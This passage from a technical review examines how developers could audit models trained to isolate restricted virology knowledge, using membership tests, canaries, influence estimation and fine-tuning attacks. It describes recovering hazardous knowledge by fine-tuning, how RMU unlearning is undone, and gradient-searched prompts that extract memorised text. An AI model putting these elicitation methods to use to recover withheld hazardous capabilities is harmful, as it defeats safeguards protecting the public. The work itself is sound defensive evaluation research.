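2. Add the chosen document to the labelled virology data, hold out the other, and train as planned.
3. Ablate the modules and measure the core's loss on every document.
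4. Measure the loss of filtered reference models on the same documents.
5. Compare the two groups:

gain(d) = reference models' average loss on d − core's loss on d

trace = average gain of inserted documents − average gain of held-out documents

The reference models remove most of the differences in difficulty, but the threshold for calling a document a member has to come from the held-out virology documents. A core that has learned some virology will predict the held-out papers better than a filtered model does, so a threshold set from the reference models would make those papers look like members. In one of Banaei and colleagues' tests, a cutoff that should have flagged 1% of non-members flagged 48% of them.

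The average gain of the held-out documents is worth reporting separately because it measures what the core learned about virology in general. Subtracting it is right for the publisher, who wants to know whether its own articles affected the core, but it removes the number that matters most to the biosecurity team.

Two controls would make the result easier to trust. With the virology module switched on, the test should detect many of the inserted documents. If it can't, its failure to detect them in the core is weak evidence that the core didn't learn from them. On a filtered model, the test should do no better than guessing. If it does better, that would suggest the permitted data contains a copy of the documents or the test has a mistake.

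GRAM allows a finer comparison because it randomly selects which virology batches update the core. In the 800-million-parameter model, a document that appeared three times in training would have a one-in-eight chance (0.5³) of never updating the core directly. The developer could record which documents never did, and any trace of them in the core would have to come through an indirect path, such as a module that was active on web text. The developer could also add a few more pairs to the permitted data without labels, to test whether the module absorbs them.

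The number of pairs depends on how faint a trace the developer wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a one-sided test at the 5% level,

pairs needed ≈ 6.2 / d²

where d is the average difference within pairs divided by its standard deviation. In Banaei and colleagues' unshielded model d was 0.71, so 13 pairs were enough. If a shield reduced the trace to a tenth and left the spread unchanged, the audit would need about 1,200 pairs. At a hundredth, it would need about 120,000, which is three times the number of sequences in Roland and colleagues' virology corpus. A strict mask could easily leave traces that small, so failing to find one would be weak evidence that none exist.

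### What to plant

Canaries are useful because a developer may not have thousands of unpublished virology papers. A random string is easy to recognise later, but it is unlike anything in the corpus. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) instead prompted a language model to write canaries at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. The resulting text is odd enough to leave a strong trace but still resembles the real data. They tested this by fine-tuning a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on the Enron emails, with 3,000 canaries inserted and 3,000 held out.

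Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting canaries in the run that produces the final model, so that the audit covers the model people will use. Because the canaries are synthetic, developers can read and repeat them without exposing anyone's data. To audit text that a model writes, they fine-tune a second model on that text and test it for the original canaries, which detects faint influences spread over many passages. A developer whose core is trained on rewritten web pages could use this method to check whether canaries from the restricted data reached those pages.

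### An audit from a single run

Auditing differential privacy used to require training hundreds of models, some with a particular canary and some without it. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) showed how to do it by training one model. The auditor flips a separate coin for each of m canaries, adds a canary to the training data if its coin lands heads, and then trains the model. Next, the auditor scores every canary, guesses that the highest-scoring ones were included and the lowest-scoring ones were left out, and may decline to guess on the rest.

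Their theorem limits how often these guesses can be right. If the training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private and the auditor makes r guesses, the number of correct guesses W satisfies

Pr[W ≥ v] ≤ Pr[Binomial(r, p) ≥ v] + a small term for δ, where p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

When δ is zero, the auditor can do no better than if each guess were independently correct with probability p. When ε is also zero, p is one half.

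Suppose a developer plants 1,000 canaries, guesses on all of them from the ablated core, and gets 600 right. The 95% lower limit on the success rate is about 0.574, because at any lower rate 600 or more correct guesses would turn up less than 5% of the time. Setting p to 0.574 and solving for ε gives

ε ≥ ln(0.574 / 0.426) ≈ 0.30

The core therefore depends on the canaries, and the developer can reject any claim of a smaller ε at that level of confidence. With 520 correct guesses, the lower limit on the success rate is about 0.494. Random guessing would get 520 or more right about 11% of the time, so this result is not reliable evidence that the core depends on the canaries. The developer would need at least 527 correct guesses to get a lower limit on ε above zero.

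Declining to guess on uncertain canaries can make the audit much stronger when only a few canaries leave clear traces. Suppose the developer had decided beforehand to guess on just the 100 most extreme scores and got 90 right. The lower limit on the success rate would be about 0.84, which means ε would be at least 1.6. If guesses on the other 900 canaries were no better than chance, guessing on everything would give about 540 correct answers and lower the limit on ε to 0.06.

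The theorem makes few assumptions about the model, but it is strict about the procedure:

- Each canary needs its own fair coin, independent of the others.
- The auditor must fix the canaries before flipping the coins.
- The guesses may depend on the coins only through the output of training, which here is the ablated core. An auditor who also looks at the module is testing the core and module together.
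- δ must be small. The extra term is at most 2mδ, or 0.02 for 1,000 canaries and a δ of 0.00001, and is usually far smaller.

If the developer instead flips one coin per matched pair, each flip swaps one document for another, so the limit applies to replacing a document rather than adding one.

A lower limit on ε can refute a claim of privacy but can't establish one. Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier with a proven ε of at most 4, and their best lower limit was 1.8, even with access to the parameters throughout training. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) explain that single-run audits are weak partly because canaries in the same run affect one another's scores, especially when the canaries are similar. They propose designing canaries that the model represents in unrelated ways, but they tested this only on image classifiers. It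 would be hard to apply to a virology audit, where the canaries should all resemble virology papers and therefore one another.

### What a null result leaves open

A weak attack may fail even if the model learned from the restricted data. On the same model and documents, Banaei and colleagues got an AUC of 0.519 from the loss alone and 0.767 when they compared it with the twin's loss, so a tester without the twin would have detected almost nothing. The result also depends on how good the reference model is. Using a model trained on the same data in a different order as the reference gave 0.745, but using the published model from before the final stage gave only 0.603. Filtered reference models should therefore match the shielded run as closely as possible.

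Better statistics might reveal more. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attacks fine-tuned models by concentrating on the tokens they predict wrongly, where it finds memorisation is clearest. Banaei and colleagues similarly raised their AUC to 0.816 by adding a score based on each document's least likely tokens. An ablated core gets many specialist words wrong, so it may help to focus on those words. Neither method uses gradients or internal activations, which an attacker with the core's parameters could also examine.

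Traces also fade during training. In Banaei and colleagues' run, documents inserted in the first sixth of the final stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. Documents inserted late kept more of their effect, but it was smaller to begin with because the learning rate was falling, so the two groups ended up about equally detectable. They might not under another learning-rate schedule, so a developer should spread canaries through the whole run.

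Canaries can also fail to represent the documents that people care about. A made-up passage may be easier to remember than a real paper, which would make the audit exaggerate the risk. It may also be harder to learn, or the module may absorb it more completely than ordinary virology, and then the audit would miss traces of real papers. Labelled canaries can't measure what the core learns from papers that the labelling missed. File format also affects the result. When Banaei and colleagues trained on the source files of papers and tested on text taken from the PDFs, they found only about a third of the effect. A publisher that tests its own copy of an article, rather than the version the developer used, could miss most of the trace.

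### Testing a whole collection

Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a collection of documents by combining evidence that is too weak to use for any single document. This suits publishers, who rarely need to prove that a model learned from one particular article. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) imagine an author who suspects that a developer trained a model on their books. A trusted third party with access to the model's probabilities compares the suspect text with text that the developer could not have used. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that membership inference works on language models only when testers pool multiple documents.

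When Banaei and colleagues averaged the scores of ten documents, the AUC rose from 0.767 to 0.949, and with twenty it reached 0.990. With a weaker reference, the published model from before the final stage, a reliable test needed 87 matched pairs instead of 13.

The publisher still needs comparable articles that the developer never used. Unpublished drafts may differ in style from finished articles, and articles from a rival may differ in topic. Adding more documents doesn't fix either problem, because the differences are systematic. Ideally, the publisher and developer would agree on the test before training. The publisher could then hand over a random 95% of its archive and keep the rest for comparison.

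Pooling helps the biosecurity team much less, because a core can learn a fact that many papers share without retaining anything specific to any one of them. The core would then predict a held-out paper containing that fact as well as it predicts an inserted one. Dataset inference subtracts this shared gain, however many papers it pools.

A developer could test for shared knowledge by randomly choosing which facts, rather than which documents, to include in the training data. The audit might use 1,000 invented facts about fictional viruses, with each included fact appearing in twenty differently worded papers. After ablation, the auditor would check whether the core assigns a higher probability to a fact than to false alternatives more often when the fact was included than when it was left out. Repetition should make the test more sensitive. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the average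 effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exact copies, and the share of arXiv papers detected at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% with one copy to 79% with eight. Differently worded papers would probably leave a weaker trace than exact copies.

Such an audit would come closer to answering the biosecurity team's question, but invented facts are unrelated to everything else the core has learned. Real virology is connected to the biology and chemistry in permitted text, so a core might learn it more easily than invented facts.

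## Can influence estimation trace restricted data into the core?

A membership test checks a finished core for traces of documents. Influence estimation instead uses the training run to estimate how the core would have differed without certain documents, and it doesn't require training a second core. For the virology papers, that difference is the leakage, so an accurate estimate would save the developer from training filtered reference models.

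Most methods give every training document a weight of 1 if it counts normally and 0 if it is missing. They then calculate how much a query, usually the trained model's loss on some test text, would change for a tiny change in each document's weight. That change is the document's influence on the query. To predict the effect of removing a hundred documents, they add up those documents' influences.

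### Curvature, checkpoints and projections

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the classic formula into modern machine learning from robust statistics. Suppose training on n documents has brought the parameters θ to the point where the average loss is lowest. At that point the documents' gradients cancel out. Removing document z upsets the balance, and the parameters shift until the remaining gradients cancel again. How far they shift depends on the curvature, which is how quickly gradients change as parameters move. The Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives, holds the curvature for every pair of parameters. For a query q,

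change in θ ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)
change in q's loss ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

In a model with one parameter, 1,000 training documents and a curvature of 2, the loss gradient might be 0.4 on a virology paper and 0.3 on the query. Removing the paper would then raise the query's loss by about 0.00006 (0.3 × 0.4 / (2 × 1,000)).

The Hessian of an 800-million-parameter core would have 6.4 × 10¹⁷ entries, far too many to compute. A method called EK-FAC treats each weight matrix separately and approximates its part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 1,024, this replaces about 18 trillion numbers with 18 million. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million parameters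 or more, the first use of influence functions at that size. The drawback of EK-FAC is that it ignores all the Hessian entries that link different matrices.

TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and other researchers introduced in 2020, avoids the Hessian. It uses copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints, and adds up

score(z, q) = sum over checkpoints of r · ∇L(z) · ∇L(q)

where r is the learning rate. A training step on z moves the parameters by −r∇L(z), which lowers the loss on q by about r∇L(z) · ∇L(q). A high score therefore means that training on z helped directly with q.

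TRAK (2023) compresses each document's gradient into a short vector by random projection, then treats the network as a linear model of those vectors. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports that TRAK needs k(N + n) gradients for N training documents, n queries and k checkpoints.

### Two wrong answers for a masked core

All these formulas multiply the query's gradient by the document's gradient, and a shielded model has two candidates for the document's gradient. One is the gradient that the optimiser applied to the core. A strict mask sets this gradient to zero for every labelled virology paper. TracIn therefore gives each paper a score of zero whether or not the paper influenced the core through a module, so the score is not evidence about leakage.

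The other candidate is the ordinary gradient without the mask, which standard software would compute by default. It gives virology papers non-zero scores even when the shield is perfect. It would also do so in a filtered model that never trained on them, because the formulas accept any document as z. The scores show which papers resemble the query, as the model represents them, rather than which papers shaped the model. A developer could check for this by running the same estimator on a filtered reference model. If the papers score as highly there, their high scores in the shielded core are not evidence of leakage.

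GRAM falls between these cases because about half of its virology batches update the core. TracIn would count those direct updates but miss any influence that reached the core through the module.

The same problem arose earlier in generative adversarial networks (GANs), where a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Only the discriminator trains on real images, so removing one affects the generator only indirectly. *Influence Estimation for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Terashita, Ohashi et al., 2021) estimates this indirect effect by calculating how a change in one model's parameters alters the other model's gradients. *Data Cleansing for GANs* (Terashita, Ohashi and Hara, 2025) argues that simple extensions of methods without second derivatives can't capture this effect. The same argument applies to a core and its modules.

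### The missing term

Writing out training step by step shows the indirect effect. Let c be the core's parameters and m the module's. Let dc and dm be how much c and m would differ if one restricted document had been missing. Both differences start at zero.

When the document's batch arrives, the document adds a gradient g to the module's update and nothing to the core's. Without the document, the module would not have moved by −rg, so after this step dm = rg and dc = 0.

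Next comes a batch that updates the core. In the actual run, the core's gradient is ∇cL(c, m). In the run without the document, it is ∇cL(c + dc, m + dm). For small differences, the gap between them is

∇cL(c + dc, m + dm) − ∇cL(c, m) ≈ Hcc·dc + Hcm·dm

Hcc is the rate at which the core's gradient changes as the core changes. Hcm, the cross-curvature, is the rate at which it changes as the module changes. Each run subtracts r times its own gradient, so the difference between the two cores becomes

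dc(next) = dc − r(Hcc·dc + Hcm·dm)

Since dc was zero, the first leak is −r·Hcm·dm, or −r²·Hcm·g. Every later batch that updates the core with the module on can add to this leak. If the modules are off on every batch that updates the core, Hcm is zero and dc stays at zero, which agrees with the proof that such a shield is perfect. In the two-parameter model, Hcm averages p.

The size of the leak therefore depends on how often the module is on while the core learns and how strongly it then changes the core's gradient. In Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model, the virology module was on for about one in twenty general-text batches. When a virology batch updates the core directly, each document also adds its own gradient to dc. Adam complicates the recursion but doesn't change its form, because its running averages can count as extra entries in c and m.

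A developer wouldn't need to compute the whole matrix Hcm. Terashita and colleagues work backwards from the query, and the same procedure would suit a shielded core. It begins with two vectors, u_c and u_m. The vector u_c is the gradient of the ablated core's loss on virology text. The vector u_m starts at zero, because the ablated core doesn't use the module. For each training step that updated both parts, going from last to first,

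u_m(earlier) = u_m − r(Hcmᵀ·u_c + Hmm·u_m)

where Hmm is the module's own curvature, and u_c has a matching rule. Whenever the procedure reaches a virology document's batch, that document's estimated effect through the module is r·u_m · g. One pass through the run scores every document for that query, and each product of a matrix and a vector costs only a few times as much as an ordinary gradient. For GRAM, the developer could repeat the pass with Hcm set to zero to estimate how much of the leak came from direct updates alone.

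Terashita and colleagues compared their estimates with actual retraining for 200 training examples in each of two small GANs, one of which drew handwritten digits. The estimates were better than chance in almost every test, but they became less accurate as the researchers traced further back, from one pass through the data to fifty. Their later paper bounds the error, but the bound can grow exponentially with the number of steps unless training starts close to a stable solution. Nobody appears to have tested the cross-curvature calculation on a gradient-routed language model.

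### What the Hessian formula really estimates

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that the classic formula gives fairly accurate estimates for small, shallow image classifiers but often wrong ones for deep, wide networks such as ResNet-50. On ImageNet, the estimates were highly imprecise. Their quality also depended on the query and on weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the earlier experiments and the procedures researchers use to validate such estimates.

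What counts as the right answer matters because the formula's assumptions don't hold for language models. It assumes that training ended at a unique lowest point, but developers stop training well before any such point, and the Hessian there may have no usable inverse. Practitioners therefore replace it with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that has no negative curvature, and add a damping term λ. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that the result approximates something other than retraining. They call it the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the finished parameters θ₀ and finds the θ that minimises

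(average change in the model's outputs) + ε·L(z) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θ₀‖²

A negative ε pushes the model away from document z, while the other two terms keep its outputs and parameters close to where they were. The result is more like a trained model that has been made to forget z than a model that never trained on it. The expression doesn't include the training history, so it can't account for the steps by which a module affected the core.

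Grosse and colleagues validated EK-FAC against this response function, not against retrained models, so good agreement would not show that the estimates can predict what a filtered core would be like.

### Differentiating the whole training run

Testers who compare with retraining usually report the linear datamodeling score. They choose many random subsets of the training data, each perhaps 1% of the total, and retrain the model without each subset. They record the query's loss each time and calculate the rank correlation between these losses and the estimator's predictions. A score of 1 means the estimator ranked all the subsets correctly, and guessing would score about 0. The score ignores scale, so an estimator whose predictions are all ten times too small can still score 1. That would be a serious fault in a leakage test, where the size of the effect matters.

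Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes the exact derivative of the query with respect to every document's weight. It fixes all the randomness in training, then goes backwards through the run, reloading the model's state at each step and applying the chain rule to the actual update. If that update includes the masks, the module switches and the optimiser, the derivative includes Hcm without special treatment. When they removed a random 1% of the data, MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier and 0.97 on Gemma 2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned with low-rank adapters. Its predictions were also about the right size. TRAK and EK-FAC were no better than guessing on Gemma.

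One MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. On the image classifier, TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for a single query. But they need little extra compute for more queries, whereas MAGIC needs a new backward pass, or replay, for each one.

MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which doubling a small change to a document's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training recipes are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and starting the analysis from the resulting model, which leaves out the data from those steps. A developer of a shielded model would particularly want to include that data, because the module has not yet specialised that early in training.

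Several papers from 2026 examine when unrolled estimates become inaccurate and how to reduce the compute they need. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that many methods assume the simple optimiser even when the developer used AdamW. They tested how well estimates ranked the effects of dropping single documents from single training steps. At the lowest learning rates they tried, basing the estimates on the correct optimiser raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B. At a learning rate twelve times higher, the corrected method reached only 0.28 on Llama. These were all fine-tuning or continued-training runs with low learning rates, whereas Ghosal and colleagues trained their 1-billion-parameter NULL from scratch at a rate about 80 times the highest Llama rate.

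In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to what a shielded core needs. They trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. When they ran MAGIC through all 30,518 training steps of an 86-million-parameter model, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Clipping the derivative kept the numbers finite but did not make them useful. Windows of 100 steps worked much better in a 152-million-parameter model, while multiplying gradients at one checkpoint, a one-step version of TracIn, scored near zero.

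| Work | Training covered | Estimator | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Image classifier, whole run | MAGIC | 0.96 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma 2B, fine-tuning | MAGIC | 0.97 |
| Lee and colleagues | 86-million-parameter language model, whole run from scratch | MAGIC with clipping | 0.17–0.22 |
| Lee and colleagues | 152-million-parameter language model, 100-step windows | MAGIC | 0.86–0.99 |

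A 100-step window could show whether a virology batch affects the core soon afterwards through the module. It can't show the total leak, because all the earlier virology batches have already shaped the core and the module when the window starts.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, studied how to explain many queries with fewer replays. They fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter model on 2,048 passages and tried to explain 500 queries. One replay per query gave a score of 0.995, but their best method scored 0.39 with 50 replays and 0.55 with 100. They also note that one replay can measure any weighted sum of queries. A developer who wants only the average loss on a virology test set therefore needs one replay, while checking 1,000 separate facts would take 1,000 replays or a much less accurate shortcut.

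### Switching a source on and off

Ghosal and colleagues propose a measure for NULLs that needs much less compute. NULLs have separate sinks for each source, and the measure compares the model with a source's sinks on and off. Ghosal and colleagues argue that switching the sinks off approximates retraining without the source, so the difference estimates the source's effect. They suggest using the measure to find redundant or low-value sources, and they leave its reliability as an open question.

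For leakage, the measure assumes the answer. Let L(on) and L(off) be the model's loss on an article with its sinks on and off, and let L(without) be the loss of a model that never trained on the article. Then

L(without) − L(on) = [L(off) − L(on)] + [L(without) − L(off)]

The left side is the article's full effect, the first bracket is the part the switch measures, and the second is the part the core kept. If the loss is 3.0 without the article, 2.9 with the sinks off and 2.4 with them on, the full effect is 0.6 but the switch measures only 0.5. The switch misses the 0.1 that leaked into the core because the core is the same whether the sinks are on or off, so anything it kept cancels out.

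The switch can also overstate what the source contributed, because any damage from the ablation is counted as part of that contribution. The result also depends partly on the similar article whose sinks replace the ones switched off.

The switch is probably good enough for choosing training data when the core keeps little of each source. It works least well for facts that recur across many sources, because NULLs store those facts in the core. If a virology finding appears in a thousand separately labelled papers, the switch could show almost no effect for any one of them. Treating the whole corpus as one source would help, but the developer would still need L(without) to measure what the core had kept. Switching a GRAM module on and off has the same limitation.

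### From single papers to a whole corpus

The biosecurity team needs an estimate for the entire virology corpus, and adding up the influence of each paper can greatly underestimate it. Suppose the core's loss on a fact is 0.5 + 4.5/(k + 1) after it has learned from k papers that contain the fact. With 1,000 papers, the loss is about 0.50. Removing any one of them raises it by only 0.0000045, because the core still learns the fact from the other 999. These 1,000 individual effects add up to 0.0045, but removing all the papers raises the loss by about 4.5, a thousand times more.

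Lee and colleagues found a real case of this kind. In their short windows, worked arithmetic examples included many of the most helpful and most harmful passages, and the examples' average influence was near zero. But when they removed all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed a random selection of the same size. The removals covered eight passes through the data instead of one short window, so the two measurements are not strictly comparable. Even so, nobody could have predicted the collapse from the average influence.

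Older work on group influence was more encouraging. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that predicted group effects correlated surprisingly well with actual ones on several real datasets, though the predicted sizes had large errors. They also showed that this correlation need not hold in general. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, improved group estimates by adding second-order terms, which account for interactions between documents, but they demonstrated this on linear models.

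Removing the virology corpus would return the virology module almost to its untrained state, so dm would be far too large for the approximation behind the cross-curvature formula. The corpus is under 1% of the training text, no larger than the random subsets on which MAGIC does well, but its documents all concern one subject. Removing a random 1% of the data would leave about 99% of the virology text in place.

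Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, makes the same criticism of additive methods and proposes calculating higher-order effects as well. For a prediction error of ε, the preparation takes roughly 1/ε² times as much compute as training, ignoring some smaller factors, so an error of 0.1 would take at least a hundred times the training compute. The guarantee depends on an assumption about how quickly the higher-order effects shrink, which Gunn has checked only in minimal experiments with a tiny model. The assumption is also harder to satisfy with more deletions, because the variance of the order-r term can grow as (4d)^r for d deleted documents. With 39,000 virology sequences, the squared size of the effects would need to shrink by a factor of more than 156,000 with each further order.

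A developer could instead give the whole restricted corpus a single weight and train models with that weight at 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 to see how the core changes. But the model with a weight of 0 is a filtered reference model, so the developer could compare the core with it directly, without the intermediate models.

A usable estimate would therefore have to follow the actual masks and optimiser, include the cross-curvature, cover the whole run, handle the removal of thousands of related documents and predict the size of the effect. The developer would also have to average it over seeds, because Lee and colleagues found that rankings of individual passages had correlations of at most 0.09 between runs that differed in seed, batch size or optimiser. No published method meets all these requirements for pretraining.

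Retraining without the corpus also takes less compute. One MAGIC replay uses as much as training three to five filtered reference models, and its result applies to only one seed. The reference models would directly measure the effect of removing the corpus, with ordinary seed noise as the main source of error. The comparison has to control for changes in the rest of the training mix, though. When Lee and colleagues removed web text, arithmetic rose from 50% to 57% of the remaining data, which could explain why the model then solved 15 more problems.

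Influence estimates are worthwhile when a developer has too many candidate documents to retrain without each one in turn. If the comparison with filtered models reveals a leak, the developer could run MAGIC over short windows at several points in training to estimate which virology papers affect the core most and whether they do so through the module. Retraining without those papers would then test the estimate.

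## Can the missing knowledge be recovered or inferred?

A core model can fail at virology because it lacks the knowledge, or because it has the knowledge but can no longer use it. For example, the knowledge might have reached the output through the deleted module. You can't distinguish these cases by loss alone. You often can by fine-tuning the core on some virology data, because a model tends to recover hidden knowledge faster than it could learn the same thing from scratch.

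*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) tested that assumption in models that keep learning while in use. It compared associations that a model had once learned with ones it had never learned, keeping the names, possible answers, sentence templates and amount of training the same. In every run, the model relearned the old associations faster than it learned the new ones, with an average advantage of 0.177 nats, the usual unit for language models' losses.

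However, any model learns something from fine-tuning, even one that has never seen the subject. If a core reaches an ordinary model's virology loss after 300 steps, the result is hard to interpret without putting a filtered reference model through the same fine-tuning. If the filtered model also needs 300 steps, the core shows no sign of hidden knowledge. If it needs 3,000, the core probably already had some knowledge of virology.

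### Fine-tuning until the loss returns

Shilov and colleagues ran this comparison on their Wikipedia models. They fine-tuned all the parameters on an equal mix of biology and other articles until the biology loss fell to that of an ordinary model. Each step included about 260,000 tokens of biology. For contrast, they applied RMU to an ordinary model. RMU is an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal activations on unwanted text and is meant to preserve them on other text.

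| Model | Steps to regain the ordinary model's loss | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM, after ablation | 350 | 92 million |

RMU had mostly hidden the biology, whereas SGTM was as hard to retrain as the filtered models. This rules out a large store of hidden knowledge in SGTM, but the test is too coarse to detect a small one. The training set contained only about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion), and the attacker had to supply two-thirds of that amount to recover the knowledge. At face value, a leak worth a million tokens would shorten the recovery by four steps. All the reported step counts are multiples of 25, so the test could easily miss a difference that small.

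The early part of the curve should be more sensitive, and it is less favourable to SGTM. SGTM's general loss was higher than the filtered models', so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test from earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that roughly matched SGTM on general subjects. SGTM's biology loss fell faster than the weakly filtered model's at first, then followed the same path. Shilov and colleagues infer that SGTM had removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially.

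That inference seems right, but it doesn't show that SGTM's core knew more biology than the weakly filtered model. If the core had hidden biology knowledge, its loss should have fallen below the filtered model's, at least for a while. Instead, it fell to the filtered model's level and stayed there, erasing the extra loss that had made SGTM look better than filtering. Some of that extra loss could have been ablation damage, which a few steps of training would repair. A developer could check by fine-tuning both models first on permitted text alone, as Cloud and colleagues did to repair their networks, and then on biology. If SGTM no longer showed a fast initial drop in loss on biology, damage would be the likelier explanation.

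Rathi and Radford ran the same kind of test on their medical filters, using the learning rate that restored the ordinary model's loss in the fewest steps for each model. At 1.8 billion parameters, a document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to reach that loss as a model treated with RMU. The model that had read medical tokens without learning to predict them needed 3 times as many, and the model that had seen placeholders instead needed 13 times as many. The RMU model needed the fewest tokens even though it started with a much higher medical loss than any of the filtered models, so starting loss was a poor guide to how much medical knowledge remained.

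The gap between the two token filters matters for shielded cores because reading restricted text as context seems to have left the first model better prepared to learn the subject. Part of the gap may come from vocabulary, since the placeholder model had rarely seen many medical words even as input. A filtered reference also sets a low standard if its filter missed a lot, as the document filter's weak result illustrates.

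### Fine-tuning on a small sample

Roland and colleagues gave the attacker a fixed amount of data instead of a target. They call this elicitation, an attempt to bring out a capability that a model seems to lack. On the children's stories, they fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 sequences from each removed topic, or about 33,000 tokens per topic. The table shows compute ratios on those topics. The last column again corrects for general strength by dividing by the model's earlier score on permitted stories.

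| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After ÷ permitted stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.780 | 0.870 | 0.91 |
| GRAM | 0.766 | 0.855 | 0.91 |
| Frozen core with adapters | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.92 |
| Copies of a core, one fine-tuned per topic | 0.722 | 0.806 | 0.92 |
| MaxEnt | 0.840 | 0.983 | 1.02 |

Fine-tuning improved GRAM and filtering by almost the same amount. MaxEnt, the unlearning method, closed 89% of its gap with the ordinary model, compared with 38% for GRAM and 41% for filtering. These percentages slightly overstate the recovery, because the ordinary model did not receive the same fine-tuning, which would have improved it too.

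The experiments with different masks show that the test detects leakage when researchers deliberately allow it. When Roland and colleagues let more restricted batches update the core, its score after fine-tuning rose from 0.78 with a complete mask to 0.97 with none. But the score before fine-tuning also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89, so fine-tuning added 0.09 with a complete mask and 0.08 with none. In this experiment, fine-tuning revealed little that the plain loss had missed. Leaving modules on for more of the permitted stories lowered the score after fine-tuning from 0.90 to 0.83, which gives no sign that this path carries usable knowledge into the core.

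For the 800-million-parameter models, the attacker had 512 sequences from each subject, about half a million tokens or 1.3% of that subject's training text. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned for up to 200 passes through this sample, at a quarter of the peak pretraining learning rate, and kept the best result. GRAM and the frozen core with adapters resisted the attack about as well as filtering did, but fine-tuning undid most of MaxEnt's effect.

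Roland and colleagues gave the attacker the same half-million tokens at every model size. That was about 22% of each subject's training text for the 50-million-parameter model, but only 0.2% for the 5-billion-parameter one. Larger models recovered less of the removed knowledge, but one would expect that when the attacker's share shrinks a hundredfold, so the trend with scale looks more reassuring than it is. They acknowledge this, and say that an attacker with much more data or compute should partly succeed even against a filtered model.

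Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover. This seems to be the opposite trend, but the two results are compatible because pretraining compute grows so quickly with model size that a smaller share can still be a larger amount. A developer needs to know both how much a model recovers from a fixed sample and how large a sample it needs to recover fully.

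Filtered models have held up against much larger attacks. *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned its models for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens, and the filtered ones resisted better than the other defences in every case but one. The exception was an attack on the model's internal activations, which worked on multiple-choice questions but not when the model had to complete a sentence with the answer. The researchers suspect the model had learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. A test of a shielded core should therefore include both formats, or better test-taking could be mistaken for recovered knowledge. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text weakened the safeguards added after training but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. That test would be easy to repeat on a routed core, and relevant because many users fine-tune models on harmless text.

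### Passages from the Harry Potter books

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether an attacker could recover the Harry Potter books from a NULL model with the books' sinks turned off. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 3.8 billion tokens of web text and the seven books, and a second model of the same size on the web text alone. They then fine-tuned both on one part of the books and measured the loss on another part. This is better than testing on the fine-tuning text because it shows whether fine-tuning on some passages helps the model recover others.

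The two models' losses fell along closely matching curves. An ordinary model that was further trained to unlearn the books lost that protection within 10 steps. Passages share characters and places, so even a model that had never seen the books should improve on the held-out part. The comparison with the NULL model accounts for that improvement.

They also searched for prompts that would make the models reproduce text from the books. The search used the model's gradients to choose the tokens of the prompt, which can look like nonsense to a reader. The measure was

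adversarial compression ratio = length of the reproduced text / length of the shortest prompt that produces it

If a 10-token prompt produces 40 tokens of a book, the ratio is 4, which suggests that the model had memorized much of the text. If the prompt has to be as long as the passage, most of the information may come from the prompt. With its sinks off, the NULL model had a ratio similar to that of the model never trained on the books.

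The prompt search suits a publisher worried about copied passages. It covers less of the biosecurity team's concern, because a core model's output could explain a finding without reproducing a sentence from any paper. As in the Wikipedia tests, some other sinks also stayed on, so the attacks tested more than the shared neurons.

### Do unrelated facts come back?
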